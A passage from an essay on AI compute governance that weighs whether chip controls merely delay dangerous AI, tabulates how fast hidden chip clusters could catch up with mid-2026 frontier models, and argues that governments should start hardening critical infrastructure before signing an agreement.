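Some researchers instead conclude that if holders of old chips will eventually be able to build dangerous systems, controls on chips can only delay this, and governments should use the delay to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2025), which Scher and colleagues cite, argues more generally that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more people can develop them, so societies also need to reduce the harm that a given system can do.

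The delay that controls could cause depends on the size of the hidden cluster and how fast algorithms improve. The table gives the number of years until a hidden cluster could train, within one year, a model equal to the leading ones of mid-2026, assuming 10% of its chips fail each year.

| Hidden cluster | 3-fold progress a year | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 4.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
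| 10,000 H100e | 2.1 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

The faster rates apply to a project that is catching up, so the holder of 1,000 chips would probably need one and a half to three years if the methods became public.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap and extremely hard to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage at first. Engineers might one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI systems able to attack them would probably exist before the engineers finished.

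This reply shows that defences can't replace controls, but it also strengthens the case for using any delay well. Two years could be long enough to repair the software that runs a country's power grid, but far too short to protect a population against an engineered disease. Scher and colleagues' plan includes joint work to make critical infrastructure more resilient, but only in its fifth stage, after the full agreement is in force. Since the holders of missed chips start catching up with the leaders of 2026 immediately, governments would do better to begin that work before they sign.
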